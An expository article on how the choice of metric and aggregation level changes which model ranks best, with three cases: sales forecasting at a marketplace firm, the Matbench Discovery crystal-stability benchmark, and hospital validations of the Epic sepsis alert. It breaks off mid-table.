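For total sales, the firm's method has a WMAPE of 0% and the smoother method 9%. Pooled over the two customers, the figures are 68/55 = 124% and 35/55 = 64%. The pooled figures are higher because the pooled calculation takes the absolute value of each customer's error before adding, so the firm's errors of −34 and +34 do not cancel. Volume weighting cannot explain the difference, since both calculations use it.

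The same thing happens with squared errors. If $e_c$ is the error on customer $c$, the squared error on the total is

$$\left(\sum_c e_c\right)^2 = \sum_c e_c^2 + \sum_{c \ne d} e_c e_d$$

A per-customer score contains only the first sum on the right. With 1,887 customers, the first sum has 1,887 terms and the second has about 3.6 million. If a method's errors on different customers are unrelated, the products in the second sum are negative about as often as they are positive, and they roughly cancel. If the method makes the same mistake on everyone, such as missing a rise across the whole market, nearly all the products are positive.

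Suppose one method's forecast for each customer is typically off by 10 orders, and its errors are unrelated across customers. A second method has unrelated errors of only 5 orders, but it also forecasts one order too few for every customer. The second method has the lower RMSE per customer, 5.1 against 10. On the total for all 1,887 customers, however, its error is about 1,900 orders and the first method's is about 434, because unrelated errors grow with the square root of the number of customers and the shared error grows in proportion to that number. The two methods have equal error when the evaluator sums orders over groups of 75 customers.

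A forecast that copies last year's figures repeats every customer's unusual months, which adds a lot of error for a single customer but very little to a large total. It also captures the overall market's seasonality and growth, which matter most for the total.

Islam and Mohammed tested this explanation on artificial panels where they could control how spiky the customers were. As they made the customers spikier, the firm's method fell from first to last per customer but stayed first or second on the total in 44 of 45 panels. When they made the customers far spikier than the marketplace's, the total became spiky too, and single methods began to beat the firm's method on the total as well.

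### Splitting the total into groups

If cancelling is the cause, the firm's method should do gradually worse against the other methods as the groups get smaller. Islam and Mohammed divided the customers into 5, 25, 125 and 625 groups by size, added up the sales within each group and ranked the methods again. The firm's method did worse at every step.

They then repeated the exercise with random groups, in case sorting by size had caused the pattern. The table shows the places by WMAPE.

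| Groups | Customers in each, on average | Place of the firm's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,887 | 2 |
| 5 | 377 | 6 |
| 25 | 75 | 10 |
| 125 | 15 | 15 |
| 625 | 3 | 16 |

The decline is just as steady but comes later than with groups sorted by size. Each random group contains some of the large customers, so its totals are smoother than those of a group with only small customers.

The rank of the firm's method depends less on the type of customer than on whether the forecasts are scored in total or per customer. Islam and Mohammed sorted customers into four classes by how often and how unevenly they buy, and the firm's method ranked between 22nd and 24th of 25 in every class. DeepAR, a neural network that learns from all the customers together, ranked first overall but led in only two of the four classes.

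### Walmart sales and Australian tourism

The findings might be specific to one marketplace, so Islam and Mohammed ran the same evaluation on the M5's Walmart data, summed by month. They used seven simple methods, one of which has the same form as the firm's method. The table shows that method's rank by mean RMSSE at each level.

| Level | Series | Place, of 7 | Methods significantly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
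| All sales | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Store | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Category in a store | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Department in a store | 70 | 4 | 0 |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 7 | 6 |

Adding five pretrained models changed the winner on the total, but the firm-style method still ranked worse at finer levels. It came second of 12 on the total, fourth on store totals and last per product. FlowState, a pretrained model, won on the total, and a simple smoothing method won per product. The M5 data are public, so the pretrained models may have been trained on them. That would make those models look more accurate than they are, but it can't explain why the firm-style method was also last of seven per product before they were added.

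Simple methods are not always best on totals. Islam and Mohammed point out that the M5's winning teams beat the organisers' benchmarks by the most at the upper levels and by only a few percent per product. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) compares six ways of forecasting the M5's probability distributions. A neural method called HINT ranks first for products and for products within a state, but third overall because it does worse on the larger sums. A method's rank at one level is therefore weak evidence of its rank at another.

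The third data set was Australian tourism, with 304 monthly series of visitor nights by region and purpose of travel. These series are seasonal and fairly smooth, so adding them up should cancel much less. The firm-style method again came first of seven on the national total and last per series, but the gaps were smaller. Only one of the six other methods was significantly better than it per series, compared with all six on the Walmart data.

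Significant differences are also harder to detect in a smaller data set. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeatedly sampled 304 series from the Walmart data. In every sample, the firm-style method came last and three to six methods beat it significantly, so the number of series alone does not explain the weaker result on tourism.

The right level of aggregation depends on who uses the forecast. A finance department that needs the total for next quarter could reasonably keep the firm's method. Field Nation's system has to forecast sales for each customer every month, so the per-customer ranking is the relevant one.

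### Forecast ranges

Many companies also publish a range around each forecast. Islam and Mohammed built every method's ranges the same way, from that method's past errors, and scored them on their width and on how far the actual values fell outside them. The methods' ranking on ranges had a correlation of only 0.39 with their ranking on single-number forecasts. For customers who buy rarely, the correlation was 0.02, and the best method on single-number forecasts came eleventh on ranges.

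This finding did not hold on the Walmart data, where the correlation was 0.89 with both seven and 12 methods. Islam and Mohammed could not find the reason. In both datasets, however, the forecast ranges contained too few of the actual values, especially for the spikiest series. Field Nation's ranges should have contained 95% of actual values but contained about 92% for steady customers and 74% for the spikiest. On the Walmart data, the firm-style method's ranges contained 86% for steady products and 68% for the spikiest.

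### When almost every difference is significant

The number of "significantly better" methods in the tables above depends heavily on how many errors the evaluator pools. Islam and Mohammed used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two methods' squared errors by its standard error. If the errors are independent, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of errors, $n$, so an average difference is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations.

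On the Walmart total, the test had 120 errors per method, so a difference between methods had to reach about 0.18 standard deviations to be significant. Per product, it had 1,395,906 errors, and a difference of 0.0017 standard deviations, about a hundred times smaller, would be enough. Islam and Mohammed conclude that significance is nearly automatic once an evaluation pools tens of thousands of errors, and they advise also reporting how far apart the methods rank.

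On a very large number of series, even small differences in accuracy can become statistically significant. Hewamalage and colleagues, in their review of forecast evaluation, see nothing wrong with this, because the results are then more reliable. A significance test does measure whether a difference is likely to be real, but a real difference can be too small to matter. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, for example, Kolassa (2021) reports that the winning team had a lower squared error than the best simple benchmark on only 58.5% of the series, which he calls significant but not overwhelming. With 30,000 independent series, 58.5% would be about 30 standard errors from an even split.

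The series are seldom independent, however. In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (2020), Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues compared OECD and IMF forecasts of economic growth in 29 countries. Shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis affected the forecasts for many countries at once, and the differences between the two forecasters' errors were also correlated across countries. The researchers built tests that allow for this correlation and found little difference in accuracy.

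Customers of one marketplace are also affected by the same economy, so their differences may be correlated. If the correlation between any two customers' differences is 0.05, then 1,887 customers give about as much information about the average difference as 20 independent customers would, because $1887/(1 + 1886 \times 0.05) \approx 20$.

Sikder and Pillutla show how this affects a leaderboard. BOOM, a forecasting benchmark with 2,554 series, separates all nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten if each series counts as an independent source, but only five if the series are grouped into their 23 subject domains. In the Field Nation data, each six-month forecast also overlaps the next by three months. Spacing the forecast dates six months apart in the Walmart data did not change any rankings.

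The total has the opposite weakness, because it is a single series. Hewamalage and colleagues added up the M5's sales over all products and all 28 test days, leaving one number to predict for each half of the data. The rankings of the 50 leading teams on the two halves had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.99 for unweighted RMSSE at the product level. The firm's method ranked second of 19 with no method significantly better, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since few methods could have beaten it by a significant margin on so little data.

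### An error in the denominator

For each customer, Field Nation's live system scores the candidate methods on earlier forecasts, discards those with a large average bias and averages the forecasts of the three best. Islam and Mohammed replayed this rule on 5,832 combinations of customer and forecast date, using only the data available at each date. The mean RMSSE was 0.946 for the firm's old method, 0.724 for the rule and 0.540 for the best single method chosen with hindsight. The rule therefore closed 55% of the gap between the old method and the hindsight choice.

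Their first run had found the opposite, with the rule substantially worse than the old method and a test statistic that seemed overwhelming. This was because they had divided the rule's error by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE instead of its RMSE, which RMSSE requires and which they had correctly used for the other methods.

Because MAE is never larger than RMSE, the mistake could only make the rule look worse. Suppose the seasonal naive forecast missed a customer's sales by 0, 0, 0 and 20. Its MAE is 5 and its RMSE is 10. If the rule has an RMSE of 6 and the old method has 8, their correct scores are 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing the rule's RMSE by the MAE instead gives 1.2, so the rule appears to lose to the old method.

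Based on the final figures, the mistake must have inflated the rule's score by at least 31% to reverse the result. RMSE is about 25% higher than MAE for normally distributed errors, which would not have been enough. The gap is larger for customers with irregular orders, whose errors are more concentrated.

A significance test would not catch this error, because the test checks for chance and the error was systematic. The wrong result also did not look absurd. Islam and Mohammed now report MASE as well, and by that measure the rule closes 49% of the gap. Another safeguard would be to run a single method through the code that scores combinations and check that its score does not change.

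The same problem can arise without a mistake in the code. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) scores forecasting models on original series and altered copies, and divides the errors on both by the variation in the original history. If it calculated a new divisor for each copy, an alteration that made the history more variable would lower the error score without improving the forecast.

### How far the evidence goes

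The full comparison of 25 methods uses one company's private data. Islam and Mohammed have released their evaluation code, but without those data others can repeat only the Walmart and tourism tests. Field Nation employs both of them and approved the publication. Their employment gives little reason to doubt the reversal, since it makes the firm's old method look bad. The result for the selection rule is more flattering to the firm, though they also report that using DeepAR for every customer would have closed 52% of the gap, nearly as much as the rule.

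The main tables use six-month forecasts. A check at 12 months gave the same ranking, but on only five forecast dates and without one of the methods. Islam and Mohammed also looked for a statistic that would predict how much a ranking will change between levels. Both of their attempts failed the tests they had set beforehand, so for now a company has to score its forecasts at each level to find out.

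## Predicting which crystals are stable

Field Nation uses the forecast quantity itself, so the size of each error matters. Materials scientists often predict a crystal's energy mainly to learn whether the crystal is stable, because only stable crystals are worth further work. Papers on models that predict this energy had mostly reported MAE and similar measures of the energy error. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2024) instead scores how well models classify crystals as stable or unstable.

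### The limit that decides stability

A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by separating into other materials. Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. DFT uses more than 70% of the materials science computing time at NERSC, a US supercomputing centre. A machine learning model is less accurate but orders of magnitude faster, so a laboratory can use it to choose which crystals to run DFT on.

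Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB, whose energy is 0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom below that of the pure elements. The atoms in a proposed new crystal, A₃B, could instead form pure A and AB, with half of the atoms in each, at an average energy of −0.20 eV per atom. A₃B is stable if its energy is −0.22 eV per atom, but at −0.18 it is 0.02 above this average and would lower its energy by separating into A and AB.

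The convex hull is the set of such limits for every mixture of elements. A crystal's hull distance is its energy minus the limit for its composition, and it counts as stable if the distance is zero or negative. The benchmark uses a fixed hull, built from DFT energies in the Materials Project, a public database of known materials. Any error in a crystal's predicted energy is therefore an equal error in its hull distance, so the MAE is the same for both, as Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains.

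However, energies relative to the pure elements span almost 10 eV per atom in the test data, while hull distances span less than 1. An MAE of 0.04 is small compared with the first range, but many crystals lie within 0.04 of the hull.

### How small errors flip the answer

Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 eV per atom, which gives an MAE of about 0.04 eV per atom. The model wrongly classifies a crystal as stable if it underestimates the energy by at least the crystal's distance above the hull. For a crystal 0.02 eV per atom above the hull, an underestimate of 0.4 standard deviations is enough.

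| True distance above the hull (eV per atom) | In standard deviations | Chance that the model calls it stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.003% |

The model has the same MAE on 1,000 crystals that are all 0.02 above the hull as on 1,000 that are all 0.20 above it. However, it wrongly predicts that about 340 crystals in the first set are stable, and it almost certainly makes no such errors in the second.

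A model with a lower MAE can misclassify more crystals. Suppose half the test crystals are 0.02 above the hull and half are 0.20 above. One model has an overall MAE of 0.04 and wrongly calls 34% of the near crystals stable. A second model has an MAE of 0.05 on the near half and 0.02 on the far half. Its overall MAE is lower, at 0.035, but it wrongly calls 37% of the near crystals stable. Its smaller errors on the far crystals reduce the MAE without changing any decisions.

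A crystal is in what Riebesell and colleagues call the "triangle of peril" when its distance from the hull is smaller than the model's average error at that distance.

### The benchmark and its first results

Wang, Botti and Marques created the test crystals by swapping chemically similar elements in known crystals, then calculated their energies with DFT. Riebesell and colleagues removed duplicates and crystals that matched the training data, leaving 215,488 test crystals, of which 32,942 (15.3%) are stable. The training set contains about 155,000 crystals from the Materials Project. The test set is deliberately larger because a real search would also cover more crystals than anyone has studied.

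The input for each test crystal is its structure before the atoms have settled into their lowest-energy positions. Finding those positions is the computationally intensive step in DFT, so a model that needed them as input would save no work.

The benchmark's main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate (TPR):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{TPR}}{\text{Precision} + \text{TPR}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

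F1 is high only if precision and the true positive rate are both high. With a precision of 0.9 and a true positive rate of 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but F1 is 0.18. F1 leaves out the true negatives, so a rule that labels every crystal unstable gets an F1 of zero, despite its accuracy of 84.7%. M3GNet, one of the first models on the leaderboard, is less accurate than this rule, at 81.3%, but has an F1 of 0.569.

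The second score, the discovery acceleration factor, is precision divided by prevalence. It measures how many times more often a model's picks are stable than random picks would be. Its maximum is 1/0.153, or about 6.5, when every pick is stable. Because prevalence is fixed, this factor ranks models exactly as precision does and does not measure how many stable crystals a model misses.

The first release compared 13 models. Six were universal interatomic potentials, which predict the forces on atoms as well as the energy and can therefore simulate how a crystal's atoms settle into position. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 and their acceleration factors from 2.9 to 5.0. The other seven had F1 scores from 0.33 to 0.57. The best potential had a precision of 0.771 and a true positive rate of 0.864, which gives an F1 of 0.815. Its acceleration factor rose from 5.0 to 6.3 when Riebesell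 and colleagues took only the 10,000 crystals it ranked as most stable.

All the models predicted too many stable crystals. Riebesell and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contain mostly stable materials, which may lead models to predict energies that are too low.

### Better on energies, worse on decisions

CGCNN is a neural network trained on relaxed crystal structures, whose atoms have moved to a low-energy arrangement. CGCNN+P is the same network also trained on randomly distorted copies of those structures, because the test structures are unrelaxed.

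| | CGCNN | CGCNN+P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAE (eV per atom) | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| RMSE (eV per atom) | 0.233 | 0.182 |
| F1 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Precision | 0.436 | 0.392 |
| True positive rate | 0.605 | 0.693 |
| Acceleration factor | 2.86 | 2.56 |

CGCNN+P has much smaller errors but is slightly worse at picking stable crystals. Its predictions cluster more tightly around a hull distance of zero, as the true distances do. This lowers the average error but puts more predictions where a small error changes whether a crystal is classified as stable.

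The two models' F1 scores differ only slightly, and both are 0.510 if the duplicate crystals go back into the test set. Their rates differ more clearly. CGCNN+P finds about 2,900 more stable crystals than CGCNN but raises roughly 10,000 more false alarms. A laboratory with cheap computing might accept that trade, but Riebesell and colleagues argue in the published version of the paper, *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (2025), that a false alarm usually costs much more than a missed crystal.

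Newer models are a stronger example. ORB v3 has a worse MAE than GRACE-2L-OAM-L (0.024 against 0.022) and a worse RMSE (0.078 against 0.068), but a better F1 (0.905 against 0.883).

MAE still separates good models from bad ones. *CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 models. All those with an MAE of 0.020 or less have an F1 above 0.9, and all those with an MAE above 0.1 have an F1 below 0.6. MAE is less reliable for choosing between models of similar quality, which is what people usually want a leaderboard for.

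### What F1 leaves out

F1 depends only on how a model classifies crystals at one cut-off, a predicted hull distance of zero. A laboratory with a limited budget would start with the crystals predicted to be furthest below the hull and stop when the money ran out, so it matters where in the ranking the model makes its mistakes.

Kang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on all 65 models with published predictions. For each model, they measured how many crystals they could list while guaranteeing a false-discovery rate of at most 10%, meaning that at most 10% of the listed crystals are expected to be unstable.

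To do this, they drew a random 5% of the test crystals as a calibration sample and looked up which were really stable. For every other crystal, they counted the unstable crystals in the sample that the model ranked as at least as stable, and computed

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such unstable crystals}}{1 + \text{size of the sample}}$$

Suppose the sample has 10,000 crystals and five unstable ones rank at least as high as a candidate. Then $p$ is 6/10,001, or about 0.0006. Among 200,000 other candidates, about 0.0006 × 200,000 = 120 unstable crystals should rank that high. If at least 1,200 candidates rank that high, no more than about 10% of them should be unstable, and the list passes. This method, conformal selection, certifies the longest list that passes.

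The largest differences were among the 25 potentials trained only on Materials Project data. When two of these had F1 scores less than 0.01 apart, one certified list was up to 7.8 times as long as the other. At a false-discovery rate of 20%, the longer list in the same pairs was at most 1.1 times as long as the shorter one.

| | Allegro-MP-L | SevenNet-l3i5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
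| Precision | 0.690 | 0.708 |
| True positive rate | 0.823 | 0.821 |
| Crystals certified at 10% | 1,484 | 11,636 |

At the usual cut-off, about 30% of the crystals that either model predicts to be stable are unstable, so F1 measures performance at a false-discovery rate of about 30%. A list with a 20% rate is fairly similar, so models with similar F1 scores also do similarly well on it. A list with a 10% rate includes only the upper part of the ranking, where two models can differ a lot with little effect on F1.

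A small difference in the ranking can also make a large difference in the length of the list. The following shares are invented.

| Crystals taken from the top of the ranking | Unstable among them, model X | Unstable among them, model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| 20,000 | 20% | 20% |

Models X and Y are never more than one percentage point apart, but at a limit of 10% the list for X has 10,000 crystals and the list for Y has 1,000. At a limit of 20%, both lists have 20,000.

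The certified length is therefore an unstable measure, and the 7.8 probably exaggerates how different the two models are. The 7.8 is an average over 20 calibration samples. With 50 further samples, the median ratio was about 9, and the ratio was between 3 and 34 in 90% of single samples. The direction of the difference is more certain, because Allegro-MP-L certified fewer crystals than the three models closest to it on F1 with every sample.

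F1 can also favour a model whose top-ranked predictions are worse. MACE-MP-0 has a higher F1 than CHGNet (0.669 against 0.612), but only 86% of the 1,000 crystals it ranks as most stable are stable, compared with 99% for CHGNet. The certified lists have 1,317 crystals for MACE-MP-0 and 6,461 for CHGNet. One likely cause is that MACE-MP-0 occasionally predicts an energy that is far too low, which Riebesell and colleagues also noticed. Such an error puts an unstable crystal at the top of the ranking, but F1 counts it the same as any other false positive.

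### Where to put the cut-off

Kang and colleagues show that calling a crystal stable when its predicted hull distance is zero or less implies a particular penalty for a failed attempt. The test set has 1.6 times as many crystals within 0.025 eV above the hull as within 0.025 eV below it. A prediction of exactly zero is therefore more likely to come from an unstable crystal whose energy the model underestimated than from a stable one whose energy it overestimated.

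They approximate the number of crystals near the hull as growing in proportion to $e^{\kappa E}$, where $E$ is the hull distance and $\kappa$ is 14.5 per eV. If a model's errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the chance that a crystal predicted at exactly zero is stable is

$$P(\text{stable}) = \Phi(-\kappa s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.03$, this is $\Phi(-0.435)$, or 33%. With $s = 0.01$, it is 44%. For the 25 potentials trained only on Materials Project data, the measured share of stable crystals among those predicted within 0.005 eV of the hull was between 19% and 46%.

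If a success is worth 1 and an attempt costs $c$, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is at least $c$. For these 25 potentials, the cut-off at zero is best only if $c$ is between 0.18 and 0.48. If $c$ is 0.7, as it might be for making a crystal in a laboratory, the cut-off should be stricter. Kang and colleagues estimate that choosing the cut-off by the chance of success would then gain the equivalent of about 13 more successes per 1,000 candidates for the typical potential.

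These chances and certified lists are valid only for candidates similar to those in the calibration sample. The test crystals came from five successive rounds of element swaps. When Kang and colleagues calibrated on the first two rounds and selected from the last two, the false-discovery rate exceeded its 10% limit for 20 of the 25 potentials. Between 100 and 500 randomly chosen DFT results from the later rounds were enough to bring the rate back within the limit.

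### The top of the leaderboard

On 25 November 2026, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT led the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, with an F1 of 0.935, a precision of 0.931 and an MAE of 0.017 eV per atom. Its acceleration factor was 6.09, close to the maximum.

Much of the progress since the first release has come from larger training sets. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100 million DFT calculations that Meta released for training. A model trained on them reached an F1 of 0.925, against 0.831 for the same design trained only on Materials Project data. At this level, the weakness that the audit found in F1 matters much less. The ten best models in the audit's main table all certified between 32,500 and 33,500 crystals at a false-discovery rate of 10%.

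The leaderboard no longer ranks models by F1 alone. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gives the formula for its combined score:

$$\text{Score} = 0.5\,F_1 + 0.4\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\kappa_{\text{SRME}}}{2}\right) + 0.1 \times \frac{0.15 - \text{RMSD}}{0.15}$$

Here $\kappa_{\text{SRME}}$ is the model's error on how well crystals conduct heat, and RMSD is its error on the positions of the atoms. The last fraction is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The top model scores 0.913. The model eqV2 M ranks 42nd with a score of 0.558, although its F1 of 0.917 is higher than the tenth-place model's 0.910. It gets only 0.05 of the 0.4 available for heat conduction because its $\kappa_{\text{SRME}}$ is 1.771. Barroso-Luque and colleagues note that models like eqV2 M, which predict forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, do poorly on such tests. For a search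 for stable crystals, the F1 column is still more relevant than the combined rank.

Whether a crystal is labelled stable also depends on the DFT settings. Barroso-Luque and colleagues compared two slightly different DFT set-ups on 423 compounds, and the energies differed by 0.0135 eV per atom on average. That is not much less than the leading model's MAE, although these compounds may not be typical of the test set.

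The list of known materials matters more. Kang and colleagues generated 8,000 new candidate crystals and ran DFT calculations on 100 that ORB v3 ranked among the most likely to be stable. Against the Materials Project hull, 98 of them were stable. Adding materials can only lower the hull, and when the researchers added competing ones from Alexandria, a larger database, only 52 of the 100 were still stable.

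## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

The crystal benchmark tested all its models on the same set, in which 15.3% of the crystals were stable. Hospitals that use the same sepsis alert have different patients, and sepsis can be several times as common in one hospital as in another. The alert's precision then differs between hospitals too, and AUROC doesn't show that difference.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software designed to detect sepsis before the staff do. Epic Systems, whose patient record software has about 41% of the US inpatient market, offers the Epic Sepsis Model. The model uses data such as vital signs and laboratory results to give every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that each hospital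 chooses.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside validations and reported an AUROC of 0.65, with results from 0.54 to 0.72 at individual hospitals. Two of the validations, both at the University of Michigan, had almost the same AUROC, 0.63 in Wong (2021) and 0.62 in Kamran (2024). But at the same threshold of 6, precision was 12% in Wong and 8% in Kamran, where sepsis was rarer.

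The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

### Four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to flag 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

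| Health system | AUROC | Prevalence | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but alerts there are less likely to be right than alerts in Oregon. Counting the alerts per 10,000 visits shows why.

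| Per 10,000 visits | MetroHealth | Oregon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 180 | 640 |
| True alerts (60% of them) | 108 | 384 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,820 | 9,360 |
| False alerts (4% and 12% of them) | 393 | 1,123 |
| Precision | 22% | 25% |

These results differ slightly from the published 20% and 26% because the false positive rates are rounded. MetroHealth's false positive rate is a third of Oregon's, but sepsis is three and a half times as common at Oregon. MetroHealth's true and false positive rates would give a precision of about 51% at Oregon's prevalence, and Oregon's rates would give about 8% at MetroHealth's.

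With its higher AUROC, MetroHealth catches the same share of septic patients as Oregon with about 500 alerts per 10,000 visits instead of about 1,500. Its staff therefore have fewer alerts to check, although any one alert is more likely to be correct in Oregon.

The difference in AUROC also depends as much on the patients as on the model. At MetroHealth, 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, against 39% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. For predicting sepsis in the next eight hours, a locally trained version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department,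 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Almost everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, so it is harder to rank septic patients above the others. Prevalence alone does not affect AUROC, but in hospitals where sepsis is common, patients without sepsis also tend to be sicker.

Choosing between the two versions of the model by AUROC gave the right result. Version 1 kept running in the background at all four health systems, so both versions scored the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. A model with a lower false positive rate at every true positive rate must have a higher AUROC and, if the patients are the same, higher precision too.

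The 60% in this comparison leaves out some septic patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour without a blood count. The excluded patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model flagged about 42% of Michigan's septic patients.

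### Many predictions in one stay

A patient who stays for a week gets more than 600 scores, and an evaluator has to decide how to count them. The figures in the first table count each visit once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with counting every prediction. The study used 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The model ran without showing its scores to staff.

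The evaluation counted each stay once, using the highest score from the whole stay for patients who never developed sepsis and the highest score from the eight hours before onset for those who did. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

They counted one prediction per patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. For each prediction, they took the patient's highest score from the last two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

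The first figure is too high because the evaluator chooses which score to use after learning the patient's outcome. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday. Monday's alert was a false alarm for anyone expecting sepsis within eight hours, but the calculation excludes it because it uses only scores from the eight hours before onset. The same alert in a patient who never develops sepsis would count as a false positive.

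Length of stay adds to the problem. Half of the patients without sepsis went home within 4.7 hours, enough time for about 19 scores at one every 15 minutes, while eight hours before sepsis allows 32. If the scores were pure noise, the highest of the two patients' 51 scores would be equally likely to be any of them, so it would belong to the septic patient 32/51, or 63%, of the time. A worthless model would therefore have an AUROC of 0.63 on such pairs. The effect is weaker in practice because real scores change little from one to the next, and it reverses for patients without sepsis who stay for many days.

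Counting each stay once shows whether the model ever flags a patient, which matters if an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. It doesn't show what the staff experience, because they have to respond to each alert separately.

Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold one hour after admission and sepsis begins at hour ten. The first alert counts as false because it comes nine hours before sepsis. A repeat at hour five would count as true, but the system is muted until hour nine. Counting the first alert as false may be too harsh on the model, since that alert could have led a doctor to watch the patient more closely. Wong and colleagues also simulated eight hours of muting, which greatly reduced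 the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

### Why two prediction-level figures differ

Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, and their AUROCs were much higher than the 0.62 at Tufts. They ranged across the four health systems from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and from 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Tufts used a horizon of eight hours, which is between these two, so the time horizon does not explain the difference.

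One likely reason is that Tufts used the general version of the model, while the four systems had tuned theirs. The locally trained model at Mass General Brigham also did well on individual predictions, with an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. But tuning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because when each stay counts once, the untuned model's AUROC of 0.86 is within the four systems' range of 0.82 to 0.92.

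The other likely reason is how the researchers combined the predictions. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they only compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. Wong and colleagues reported one AUROC for all of a site's predictions at each horizon. In an invented example, a model gives everyone a score of 20 in the first hours and 5 later.

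| | Predictions | Followed by sepsis | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hours | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Later | 10,000 | 10 | 5 |

Within each period all the scores are tied, so both AUROCs and their average are 0.5. Pooling all the predictions raises the AUROC to 0.79, because most of the septic cases come early and most of the others come late. The model has learned only that sepsis is more common soon after arrival, which doctors already know. Real data have some of this pattern. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours, and 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7 to 2.9% afterwards. The published results don't show how much of the gap comes from tuning and how much from averaging.

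The time horizon strongly affects precision but barely changes AUROC. The table shows Michigan's predictions, with the same scores and threshold in every row.

| Sepsis must begin within | AUROC | Alerts per true alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 0.75 | 69 |
| 12 hours | 0.75 | 35 |
| The rest of the stay | 0.72 | 8 |

A longer prediction horizon turns many false alerts into true ones, so precision rises while AUROC falls slightly. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Texas. Its precision was 7.6% for sepsis within six hours and 31.4% for sepsis at any time in the visit. In half of the visits that had both an alert and sepsis, the sepsis came first, so the higher figure counts alerts as correct even when they came too late to warn anyone.

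A simulated alert that fired at random had a specificity of 95.5%, about the same as the real alert's 95.3%. Any alert that rarely fires has a high specificity, whether or not it can detect sepsis.

### One threshold for all ages

Tuttle and colleagues also split the stays by age, counting each stay once and using the same threshold of 25 for everyone.

| Age | Prevalence | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
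| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
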